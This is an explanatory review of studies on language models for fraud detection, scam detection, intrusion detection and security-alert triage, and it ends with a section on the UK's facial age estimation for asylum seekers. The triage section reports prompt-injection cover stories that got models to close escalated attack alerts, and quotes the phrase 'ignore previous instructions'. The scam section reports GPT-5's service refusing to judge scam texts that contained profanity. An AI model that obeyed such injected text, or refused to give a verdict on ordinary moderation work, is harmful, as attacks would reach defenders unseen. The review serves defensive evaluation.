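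A bigger limitation is that the study didn't test a purpose-built model, such as XGBoost, on the same orders. Without that comparison, a merchant can't tell whether the fine-tuned models are worth using. All the orders also came from one payment company.

The newest commercial models in this test date from 2025, and Tan and colleagues tested only downloadable ones, so neither study measures what the strongest general models of late 2026 can do with payment records. Neither shows how well a commercial model would perform with retrieved past cases, which greatly helped the open models.

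A bank could use these models only where their speed allows. With retrieved payments from IEEE-CIS, Gemma 3-12B took about 1.4 seconds per payment and Qwen3-14B almost 11, although Tan and colleagues hadn't optimised their system for speed. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that published results support trying language models first on payments that don't need an instant answer, or as a second stage for selected cases. It also describes systems in which the language model only prepares information for another detector. A second-stage model would mostly see payments that already look suspicious, and neither of the two studies measured error rates on such payments.

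### Models pre-trained on payments

Several financial companies have used the method behind language models to train models on payments instead of everyday text. Each company pre-trains its model on its own records without fraud labels, then adapts it to fraud detection. The resulting model is neither consumer-trained nor purpose-built, and its success would not be evidence that a chatbot can detect fraud well.

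Ostroukhov and colleagues describe a model that the financial app company Revolut built with researchers from Nvidia. They pre-trained it to fill in hidden parts of records, using 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries, including card payments, trades and actions in the app. To avoid splitting numbers into several tokens, the system assigns each amount to a range based on its rank among all the amounts in the training data, and gives each range a single token. For a new task such as fraud detection or credit scoring, Revolut can train a simple classifier on the model's output or update a small fraction of its parameters.

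Revolut claims that the model outperforms its task-specific models, including in fraud detection. But the company tested it on internal data and published only relative improvements, because it considered the absolute figures commercially sensitive. A 50% improvement in recall could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. Outsiders can examine the design and try it on their own data, but they can't check Revolut's result or work out how many honest customers the model would flag.

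Visa says in *TransactionGPT* (2025) that its model, trained on billions of real transactions, detects anomalous ones significantly better than a model already in production. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a second Visa model that also uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks use when declining payments. Few outsiders could reproduce this model, since most don't have the codes. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the Brazilian bank Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace have also pre-trained models on customers' transactions.

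Ant International, a payment company, reports in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) that adapting its pre-trained model to a new line of business improved "the business metric" by 34.5% compared with training the same design from scratch. This is evidence that pre-training on the company's other payments helps, but it doesn't show that the model beats an ordinary fraud detector.

Pre-training helps with some tasks more than others. *CADENCE* notes that Revolut's model only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur, and that making the model a hundred times larger hardly changed this.

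Another approach is to pre-train a model on tables in general. TabPFN, the best-known example, takes labelled rows as input and predicts the label of a new row, much as a language model learns from solved examples in a prompt. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN's third version ranked borrowers by default risk better than CatBoost, a popular tree-based model. As the researchers made defaults rarer, down to 0.25% of cases, TabPFN's lead grew from about 0.012 to 0.035 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random borrower who repays.

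That is encouraging, because fraud is rare too. *V4FinBench* (2026) likewise found that a fine-tuned TabPFN matched or exceeded tree-based models in AUC when predicting company bankruptcies, provided the researchers chose its example rows carefully. But fraudsters change their behaviour to evade detectors, which borrowers and failing companies don't usually do. AUC also averages over all thresholds, so a model can have a higher AUC and still raise more false alarms at the threshold a bank would use.

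### Scam messages

The text of a scam message often contains evidence of the scam, such as a demand for urgent payment. Anyone who has read about scams would find this suspicious, and a general model's training data contains many descriptions of scams. Several recent tests check whether models also avoid flagging legitimate messages.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested models on 175,430 scam texts from Reddit and harmless messages from a collection of ordinary chats, asking only whether each text looked like a scam. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) compared commercial models with small ones fine-tuned on labelled messages. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) used 300 conversations created for the study about renting a home. Sixty were legitimate, but could include application fees, delayed viewings and requests for documents, which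 also occur in scams. Two older tests covered scam websites (*ScamFerret*, 2025) and spam texts (*SpaLLM-Guard*, 2025).

| Test | Model | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* | GPT-4o, prompted | 38 of 1,426 (2.7%) |
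| *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* | Gemini 2.0, prompted | 351 of 1,426 (24.6%) |
| *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* | Two small models, fine-tuned | 4 of 1,426 each (0.3%) |
| *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* | Llama 3.3, prompted | 0.5% |
| *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* | Mistral Fraud, fine-tuned | 60.2% |
| *ScamFerret* | GPT-4, prompted | 1.5% |
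| *SpaLLM-Guard* | Llama 13B, prompted | 26.4% |

GPT-4o flagged 2.7% of harmless cases in one test and 20% in another, probably because the legitimate rental conversations in the second test look more like scams than most harmless messages do. Llama 3.3 flagged only 0.5%, but its rate would probably be higher in use, because the test chats didn't include the harmless messages that are hardest to tell from scams, such as a real bank's request to confirm a payment. Even at 0.5%, only about 65% of its flags would be right if one message in 100 were a scam. In *ScamFerret*, 15 of the 18 legitimate websites that GPT-4 flagged contained phrases such as "free shipping" or promises of unusually large returns.

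Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, is the newest model in the table, and none of the tests includes the strongest models released since. It raised only one false alarm in 60 legitimate conversations, which is a good result, but with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as about 9%. A low false positive rate also means little by itself, because a model that never steps in raises no false alarms. Xu and colleagues' five models stepped in on anywhere from 0% to 96.3% of scams. Some models also warned for the wrong reason, for example by questioning a real agent's identity when the fraud was in the payment link.

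Fine-tuned models produced both the best and the worst result in the table. The two small models were trained on labelled messages like those in the test. Mistral Fraud was trained on artificial transcripts of fraud, and it flagged most ordinary chats. This suggests that the problem was distribution shift, a mismatch between training and test data, rather than fine-tuning itself.

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) compares a small fine-tuned model with a larger general one at sorting messages into scam, clean and uncertain. The small model, BERT, was fine-tuned on 1,200 messages. It reached an F1 of 0.59 on the paper's own test messages but only 0.39 on about 60,000 from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.61 on the paper's messages and 0.60 on the company's.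 This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of general models, because scammers keep changing their messages and a detector has to work on new ones.

An F1 of 0.60 is still low. The strongest model in that study on a simple prompt, a version of ChatGPT, recognised 92% of scams but only 58% of clean messages. The other 42% included "uncertain" answers as well as false alarms. The people who labelled the data had also marked 802 of the 2,742 messages "uncertain". The study covered only older models, from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

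General models also miss many scams. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% and GPT-5 missed 18.8%. The models usually recognised fake delivery notices and toll bills, which follow a template. They had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger starts a friendly conversation and asks for money much later, so the first messages may contain nothing suspicious.

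GPT-5's commercial service also refused to judge 6,149 of the scam texts because of content such as profanity. A scammer could therefore avoid a verdict by adding a swear word. The filter's operator would then have to either let refused messages through, which helps the scammer, or block them, which also blocks legitimate messages that contain profanity.

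## Can general language models detect network intrusions?

General language models have trouble with records of network traffic and payments, both of which consist mostly of numbers. Small models prompted without fine-tuning do little better than guessing unless researchers add hints to each record. A fine-tuned language model can match a purpose-built model on the network that supplied its training data, but it may flag most of the harmless traffic on another network. Language models look more promising for sorting the alerts that other detectors raise, although in several tests they also closed many alerts about real attacks.

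### Turning network traffic into text

When a laptop loads a web page, it exchanges data with a server in small pieces called packets. A *flow record* summarises one such exchange in a single row, with fields for the protocol, the duration, and the number of packets and bytes each side sent. It leaves out the content of the packets, so detectors can use flow records even when the traffic is encrypted.

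As with payments, a language model needs this row as text. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, joined each field's name to its value, as in "IN_PKTS=12" for 12 incoming packets, and strung the pairs together. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, wrote a shorter description with rounded numbers. At the top they put hints produced by simple rules, such as whether one side sent far more data than the other or whether many packets arrived in a short burst.

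### Sommer and Paxson's doubt

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked so well in products such as Amazon's recommendations but hardly ever in real intrusion detection. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Researchers usually tested detectors in a closed world, where the training data covered everything the detector would encounter. But on real networks, people install new programs, attackers change their methods, and normal traffic varies enormously between sites and even between hours. Errors are also more serious than in product recommendations, since every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

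The paper long predates today's language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about computer attacks. But that text doesn't show what normal traffic looks like on a particular company's network.

### Prompting without training

Rehman and colleagues tested small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled traffic generated for testing detectors. With only a short instruction, the models often gave the same answer for every flow. Plain-language advice on what to look for helped somewhat, but some models still called everything harmless or everything an attack.

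The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model given both the advice and the hints. It caught 87 of 102 attacks and wrongly flagged 28 of 98 harmless flows. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for attacks and harmless flows, was 0.78. That is much better than guessing, but its 29% false positive rate would make it useless on a real network.

Results on larger sets were worse. A 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.68 on 1,000 flows. On 2,000 flows, a 7-billion-parameter model with hints caught only 34% of attacks. The researchers then chose the threshold with the highest F1 on 300 of these flows and tested the model on the other 1,700. It caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless flows. Flagging every flow would have given nearly the same F1, as with the payment models in the previous section.

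The decline may be partly because the first result was lucky, since a score from 200 flows is imprecise. The model, prompt or threshold also changed between these runs, and a larger test set doesn't make a model worse by itself.

Purpose-built models did far better and were 10 to 100 times faster. XGBoost classified about 95% of the flows in the dataset's official test file correctly, and a simpler linear model 93%. The language models tested were small even for 2025, so the test doesn't show how the strongest current models would do with the same prompts.

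### The same network and a new one

Atif and Ali fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 trained on everyday text such as books and news. They updated fewer than 1% of its parameters and compared it with XGBoost trained on the same flows. The flows came from two datasets with the same fields, a version of UNSW-NB15 from a test network in Australia and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from one in Canada. They drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 harmless flows from each.

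| Trained on | Tested on | Model | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | XGBoost | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Australian | Australian | RoBERTa | 0.994 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Australian | Canadian | XGBoost | 0.81 | 87.1% | 27.5% |
| Australian | Canadian | RoBERTa | 0.66 | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Canadian | Australian | XGBoost | 0.07 | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Canadian | Australian | RoBERTa | 0.06 | 3.2% | 2.3% |

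RoBERTa's recall in its first row and the false positive rates in the last two rows are calculated from other published measures. On the Canadian network alone, XGBoost and RoBERTa were again almost tied, with F1 scores of 0.978 and 0.975.

The choice of model matters, even though these same-network results are similar. On the Canadian network, the models trained in Australia caught the same share of attacks, but RoBERTa flagged nearly three times as many harmless flows. Its F1 of 0.66 is worse than it looks, because flagging every flow in this balanced test would have scored 0.67.

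In the reverse direction, both models missed more than 96% of attacks and were close to guessing. Atif and Ali suggest that the models had learned to look for high volume, because most of the Canadian attacks were floods of traffic or repeated password guesses. Many Australian attacks were quiet, such as a single probe for a weak spot. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't record which kinds of attack each model missed.

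Ali, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry with internet-connected devices such as household appliances. They adapted SecBERT, a language model pre-trained on security texts, with 100 labelled examples per class, and tested it on kinds of attack absent from its training. With this few examples, it beat five other methods within each dataset. A model trained on one dataset worked well on the other, but the reverse gave much worse results. SecBERT's pre-training is closer to the task than a consumer-trained model's, but it still didn't transfer reliably between datasets.

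New attacks can also reduce a model's accuracy on a familiar network. Atif and Ali cite a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues in which a fine-tuned BERT's class-weighted accuracy fell from 98% to 79% when the test contained attacks from a later period.

### How test machines give themselves away

Laboratory scores can be high because the data identifies the attacker's computer. Each packet carries a number called *time to live*, which the sending computer sets and every router along the way reduces by one. Linux and Mac computers usually set it to 64, and Windows computers to 128. A packet that arrives with 62 therefore probably came from a Linux or Mac computer two routers away.

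In the Australian dataset, different machines produced the attacks and the harmless traffic. If the attacking machine's packets always arrive with a time-to-live value of 62, a model can score almost perfectly by flagging that number, without learning anything about attacks. On another network, the same model would miss attackers with Windows computers and flag innocent people with Macs. This problem, called *feature leakage*, occurs when a field predicts the label in the test data but wouldn't do so in use.

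Atif and Ali looked for such fields by checking how well each one predicted attacks on its own. They then removed the suspect fields in stages and measured how well XGBoost, trained on the Australian data, performed on each network.

| Fields removed | Fields left | F1 on the Australian network | F1 on the Canadian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
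| Also three connection settings | 29 | 0.997 | 0.81 |

The score on the home network barely changed between versions, so it did not reveal that the first two would miss over 96% of attacks on the other network. Removing the packet lengths made transfer slightly worse, perhaps because they also helped identify attacks on both networks.

The researchers used the 29 remaining fields for all the comparisons above because this set gave XGBoost its best score on the Canadian network. That was also the test network, so the comparison probably favours XGBoost. A company with no labelled attacks from its own network couldn't choose fields this way.

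Leakage may also have helped the models that Rehman and colleagues tested. The team's descriptions of the same Australian traffic included time-to-live values, and one of the team's hints marked unusual ones.

Purpose-built models can take similar shortcuts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, to recognise malicious Windows programs. MalConv partly learned to recognise the software tools used to build the programs, so it flagged 29.9% of harmless programs built with an unfamiliar set of tools, compared with 0.09% of those built with tools it had seen in training.

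### What the alarms would look like in use

Half of the flows in Atif and Ali's test were attacks, a far larger share than on any real network. The precision values below are calculated from the recall and false positive rates from the Canadian network.

| Share of flows that are attacks | XGBoost's precision | RoBERTa's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 76% | 53% |
| 12%, as in the full Canadian dataset | 30% | 13% |
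| 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.11% |

If 1,000 of a million flows were attacks, each model would catch about 871 of them. XGBoost would also flag about 274,500 harmless flows, and RoBERTa about 774,800. About one in 316 of XGBoost's flags would be an attack. For RoBERTa it would be about one in 891, which is hardly better than picking flows at random. Even this 0.1% base rate favors the models, since Axelsson assumed 0.002% for his log records.

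At this base rate, precision on the home network would also fall, to about 15% for XGBoost and about 11% for RoBERTa, even though both had F1 scores above 0.99 in the balanced test.

A security team could raise the threshold on its own network to reduce the false alarms. Atif and Ali measured each model at only one threshold, so we don't know how many attacks a model would miss at a higher one.

### When attackers disguise their traffic

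RoBERTa did better when Atif and Ali altered the attack records to resemble harmless ones. They moved each attack towards the average harmless flow, using

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

where x holds the attack's values, μ holds the harmless averages and ε controls how far the attack moves. If an attack sends 1,000 packets and the average harmless flow has 50, then at ε = 0.2 the altered record has 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 50 = 810. Fields such as the protocol stayed the same, and packet counts remained whole numbers.

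The published scores imply that at ε = 0.2, XGBoost's recall dropped from 99.9% to 45%, while RoBERTa still caught 94% of attacks. At ε = 0.5, XGBoost caught 63% and RoBERTa 90%. False positive rates stayed below 1% for both because the harmless flows didn't change. XGBoost may have missed more attacks because its decision trees use sharp cut-offs, so a small change can push a flow across one.

This result favours the language model, but the test was mild in some ways and unrealistic in others. The researchers changed numbers in a table, whereas an attacker would need to send traffic that matches those numbers and still does damage. A cleverer attacker could also imitate a harmless flow that resembles the attack, instead of the average of all harmless flows. The researchers tested both models against disguised attacks only on the network used for training, so RoBERTa's advantage may not hold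 on other networks.

Speed is a further obstacle. XGBoost processed around a million flows per second, about 5,800 times as many as RoBERTa, which processed a few hundred at most. RoBERTa's time included converting the flows to text, which would also be necessary in practice. At these speeds, the 18.9 million flows in the full Canadian dataset would take XGBoost about 20 seconds and RoBERTa more than a day.

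Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once for each network, so another run might give different rates. RoBERTa is also small and old, and a larger model might transfer better. However, Bui, Boffa and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters did no better than the much smaller BERT on their data. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned one of the strongest current models on flow records.

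### Sorting alerts

Large organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts review the alerts that detectors raise. According to *CORTEX* (2025), these centres often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. Estimates of how many are false range from around 40% to nearly 99%. In *alert triage*, someone decides whether to close an alert or pass it on for fuller investigation.

Triaging alerts suits language models better than detecting intrusions does. An alert comes with text, such as the command a user typed, and the model can look up related logs or check who owns a computer. There are far fewer alerts than network flows, so speed matters less, and a larger share of alerts are real attacks. But triage only reviews what the detector flagged, so it can't find attacks the detector missed and can wrongly dismiss ones it caught.

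*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding on an alert. The paper compared five common ways of organising the model's work, from a single pass with a few searches to several investigations followed by a vote. The simplest missed the fewest attack alerts, wrongly closing 91 of the 225 (40.4%).

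One possible reason, based on the records of these investigations, is that GPT-4.1 often treated a search that found nothing as a sign that all was well. When it searched step by step and found no records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But a search can find nothing because it used the wrong time or username. Asking the model to review its own decisions also introduced more errors than it fixed. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 right ones wrong.

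The researchers then built AIDA, a system in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The third can close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation has been thorough enough. Using the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent analysts 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. In total, analysts received 18.4% of all alerts.

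The study didn't measure analysts' time, but if an analyst needed five minutes per alert, closing the other 1,017 would save about 85 hours. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or around $1,100 a day for 10,000 alerts.

However, the test was easier than it sounds, because two kinds of alert about failed web requests made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that passed on these two kinds would have caught two more attack alerts than AIDA, with no false alarms. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts. On a smaller set with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly passed on two of 317 harmless ones. That result is more encouraging but rests on few attacks. If only 1% of alerts were real attacks, AIDA's error rates from the main test would mean that about 45% of the alerts it passed on were real.

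AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model. On a set of 300 alerts, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.95, while a Llama model of about the same size scored 0.10.

### Newer models in triage

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 135 triage cases and 25 longer investigations, aiming for the level of a junior analyst. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did significantly better than older models, especially on the harder tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Much of the investigation material came from public training exercises with published answers, so the researchers reworded it and also tried newer exercises to reduce the risk that the models would answer from memory.

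Canale tested Google's Gemini 4, at a low reasoning setting, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. He simulated a large technology company with 200 employees and 35 kinds of log, then added attacks and harmless events that looked like attacks. In one two-day simulation, the detectors caught 39 of 73 attacks. The table shows how many were still visible to analysts after triage.

| Triage | Attacks still visible | False alerts per day |
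|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on what it may close | 28 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate | 30 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 4, with rare, severe alerts going straight to analysts | 30 | 2.0 |

Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alerts but also hid 12 of the 39 detected attacks. A company that looked only at the drop in alerts would consider this a success. The models never cited an event that wasn't in the logs they received, so made-up evidence didn't cause the missed attacks.

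Attackers can reduce detection further because they write some of the text the model reads. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked in Canale's tests. Cover stories worked better, such as a program description claiming that a support team had authorised the program for an urgent repair. With up to eight attempts per attack, an attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it would otherwise have escalated. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, closing 17% of such cases with up to four attempts per attack.

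Fine-tuning didn't reliably help either. Canale trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labelled alerts and tested it on kinds of attack it hadn't seen. It wrongly closed 36% of these attack alerts. After reinforcement learning, the figure was between 43% and 86% in six runs. The rewards may explain this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was false and lost 1 if it was real, while sending it for review earned nothing if it was false and half a point if it was real. If p is the probability that the alert is real, closing it pays better on average when

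(1 − p) − p > 0.5p,

that is, when p is below 0.4. An alert with a 35% chance of being an attack deserves an analyst's attention, but these rewards favoured closing it.

Canale's safest arrangement limited what Gemini 4 could decide. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. Canale also improved how the detectors combined their evidence. In three simulations, the detectors caught 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of these depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 did not close the alerts for any of those 25, and false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, it closed the alerts for four attacks.

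Even this system caught only 14 of 81 attacks whose kinds Canale hadn't used when tuning its rules, compared with 113 of 128 attacks of familiar kinds. This was because the detectors that ran before the language model missed most of the unfamiliar attacks. His simulated company also had unusually complete logs. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, his systems found the staged intruders only once in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

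### Finding flaws is a different skill

Some language models are good at finding security flaws in software or breaking into test systems. Some of the same knowledge helps in detecting intrusions, since someone who knows how to break in also knows what traces a break-in leaves. But tests of these skills don't usually measure false alarms. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a model succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text called a flag, even if it tries fifty wrong ideas first. An intrusion detector that raised fifty false alarms for every real one would have a precision of about 2%.

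A model that looks for flaws can often check its own work by running the attack to see whether it succeeds. There is no such check for a login at three in the morning, which could be a thief with a stolen password or an employee with jet lag. Telling them apart often requires facts about the company, such as who is travelling that week, that hacking skill does not provide.

Testing for false alarms requires many harmless cases. The 25 longer investigations in Jajodia and colleagues' test were all real attacks, so they can't be used to measure how often a model raises false alarms. If a model raises none in 3,000 harmless cases, we can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that it meets Axelsson's requirement of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

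## What happened when age checks for shoppers were proposed for asylum seekers?

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, plans to use facial age estimation from 2027 on asylum seekers who say they are children. Websites and shops already use this technology to check whether customers are old enough. In a US government test, software from the Home Office's chosen supplier judged more than two thirds of 16-year-olds in border photographs to be adults. Immigration officers also make many mistakes when judging age, and nobody has published a test of whether the software would help them make fewer.

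### How software estimates an age

A developer starts with a large collection of photographs of people whose ages it knows. A program turns each face into a list of numbers, and the model learns which patterns in the numbers go with which ages. It can then estimate a person's age from a new photograph. POST, an office that briefs the UK Parliament on science, points out that, unlike face recognition, the software doesn't identify anyone. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in The Week, says the estimate is closer to "most likely between 17 and 21" than to "this person is 18".

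The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute error*, the average gap in years between the estimated and the true age. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide for the public, even the best systems are off by around 2.5 years for people between 16 and 18.

Newer systems may do better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation software from many companies. In its November 2026 results, the best algorithm was off by 1.45 years for ages 13 to 17, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. The algorithm's developer, Innovatrics, had ranked 24th for this age group with its previous version. But the test used Mexican visa photographs, so the result may not hold for exhausted teenagers from Eritrea or Sudan who have just crossed the Channel in a small boat.

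An average error also doesn't show whether the software's estimates are too high or too low. If the software is three years out for a 17-year-old, it could estimate 14 or 20, but only an estimate of 20 could put the child among adults. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that NIST's results show a general tendency to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older ones.

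### Why a shop can afford to be careful

Age checks became more common in Britain after the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites with pornography and some other harmful content to keep children out. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans have all used facial age estimation. Ofcom, which enforces the act, accepts it as one of several "highly effective" methods for checking that someone is over 18. TLT's *Determining User Age* (2026) reports that Ofcom said in October 2026 that the method could also work for a limit of 16, although some users of 16 or 17 may need photo identification as a backup. McConvey's *Home Office provides answers on using digital ID to prove age* (2026) found that uncertainty remained over its use in alcohol sales, even though supermarkets have tried it at self-checkouts.

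Because the estimates are imprecise, companies usually set a *challenge age* above the legal limit, often 25 for a limit of 18. Anyone the software estimates to be younger than the challenge age has to prove their age in another way. For example, a 20-year-old whose age the software estimates as 22 can still buy beer by showing a driving licence.

In NIST's tests, three leading algorithms estimated only 12% to 16% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or older, so a shop with a challenge age of 25 would ask the other 84% to 88% for identification. These checks inconvenience them but greatly reduce the chance of selling alcohol to a child.

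An asylum seeker who arrives without documents cannot prove their age with a driving licence. The nearest substitute is a full assessment by social workers, and the authorities treat the person as a child until it is finished. If a border agency copied the shop's challenge age and relied on the software alone, it would send most 20-year-olds into a system designed for minors, where they could share a home or a classroom with children.

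When officers mistake a child for an adult, the consequences are also far more serious than in a shop. The child goes into adult accommodation and may be detained. Biometric Update reports that the Helen Bamber Foundation has found children as young as 14 sharing rooms with adults they weren't related to. The child's asylum claim suffers too. Jha notes that children are entitled to have a responsible adult at their interview, and that officials should give them more benefit of the doubt when deciding whether to believe them.

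The best threshold depends on how these harms compare. Suppose treating a child as an adult does ten times as much harm as treating an adult as a child. By the same formula as for fraud, officers should then treat someone as an adult only if the probability that they are one is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. The Home Office hasn't published such a comparison of harms.

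### From announcement to contract

The plan became public in July 2025. In the Home Office's *Age assessment checks* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, the border security minister Angela Eagle called facial age estimation "the most cost-effective option" for improving decisions on age. She said it would be quicker than X-rays or MRI scans of bones, cost a fraction as much and need no medical procedure. She added that the technology was improving rapidly as online retailers and social media companies adopted it.

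Wide consumer use gives developers money and a reason to improve, but it mostly rewards accuracy on customers' photographs and in deciding whether someone is clearly old enough. The Home Office's guide acknowledges that NIST found a marked difference between results on arrest photographs and on smartphone pictures.

In the statement, Eagle thanked the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee, which had advised the Home Office since 2021. According to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the department had disbanded the committee days before the announcement. Two former members said nobody had consulted them about the plan. One, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspects the department wanted to avoid their criticism. EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* quotes him as saying that officials considered the members'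 expertise too specialised. Cole replied that the software interprets biological changes in the face, and that growth and ageing were exactly what the members knew about. His point about their expertise is a good one, particularly for teenagers whose growth has been affected by illness or hunger.

Eagle had hoped to start using the software in 2026. Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that testing and evaluation during procurement had taken longer than expected. In May 2026 the department awarded a £322,000 contract to Akhter Computers, a British company. The German firm Cognitec is supplying the algorithm. The department now plans to test the software throughout 2026 and start using it at the border in 2027.

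In July the Home Office (2026) told Parliament that Cognitec had trained the algorithm on its own collection of millions of faces, built up over several decades, and that the "core model" had not been trained on the department's operational data. So the Home Office is starting with a general model that hasn't been adapted to asylum cases. Cognitec isn't purely a consumer company, though. According to LBC, it already helps German and Australian border agencies verify passengers' identities at airports, and its training photographs may not all come from everyday settings.

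The department has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, to independently review its test and trial reports. The laboratory does not appear to have published a review as of early November 2026. In *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page from October, Foxglove accuses the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments.

The government has given two purposes for the software, which call for different challenge ages. The border security minister Alex Norris presented it as a way to identify and remove adults who pretend to be children. A lower challenge age would serve that purpose because officers would treat more people as adults. The department's guide emphasises protecting children, which calls for a higher challenge age.

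### The Home Office's own test

The Home Office tested the technology before announcing the plan. It refused to release the results under freedom of information law, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate. But Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy of the report, dated April 2025.

Officials ran seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. Most came from visas and residence permits, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. About 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers usually have to decide on a disputed age.

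The report mainly describes the best-performing supplier but doesn't make clear whether this was Cognitec. On average, its algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It did worse on female faces, and the average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region the error was 4.6 years, large enough for the software to mistake a 14-year-old for an adult. In 2025, people from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group among those whose ages officials questioned.

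The first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. The report also says that stress from trauma and travel appears to affect accuracy, but its authors couldn't determine whether the poor estimates came mainly from people's health or from the quality of the photographs. A better camera and good lighting would fix poor photographs, but a malnourished teenager may look older in any photograph.

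The 500 people photographed on arrival matter more to the Home Office's question than the millions of visa images, but 500 is a small sample once divided by age, sex and region. If 50 of them were 17-year-old boys from one region and the software judged half of them to be adults, its true error rate for such boys could be between about 36% and 64%.

Any such test also needs people whose ages are known, but the software is meant for people whose ages are in doubt. Social workers' later decisions can only partly substitute for known ages.

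The Home Office gave Parliament a much more favourable account in its July answer, saying that its tests on about 2.5 million images had shown "promising performance and accuracy". Both accounts could be accurate if the software did well on visa photographs of adults and badly on teenagers arriving from Africa, but outsiders can't check this without the full report.

### NIST's test of Cognitec

NIST publishes results for Cognitec's algorithm, which the company submitted in April 2026. Lighthouse Reports extracted the data behind the charts on NIST's website and looked at how often the algorithm estimated 16-year-olds to be 18 or over.

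Two of NIST's four sets of photographs are especially relevant. In one, immigration officers photographed people at the border with webcams, often in a hurry, so some faces are badly lit or turned to one side. The other set comes from interviews at an immigration office, with proper lighting and plain backgrounds. Cognitec's software judged more than two thirds of 16-year-olds in the border photographs to be adults, and more than a third of those in the interview photographs. Jha attributes the first figure to the leaked Home Office report, but it comes from NIST's data.

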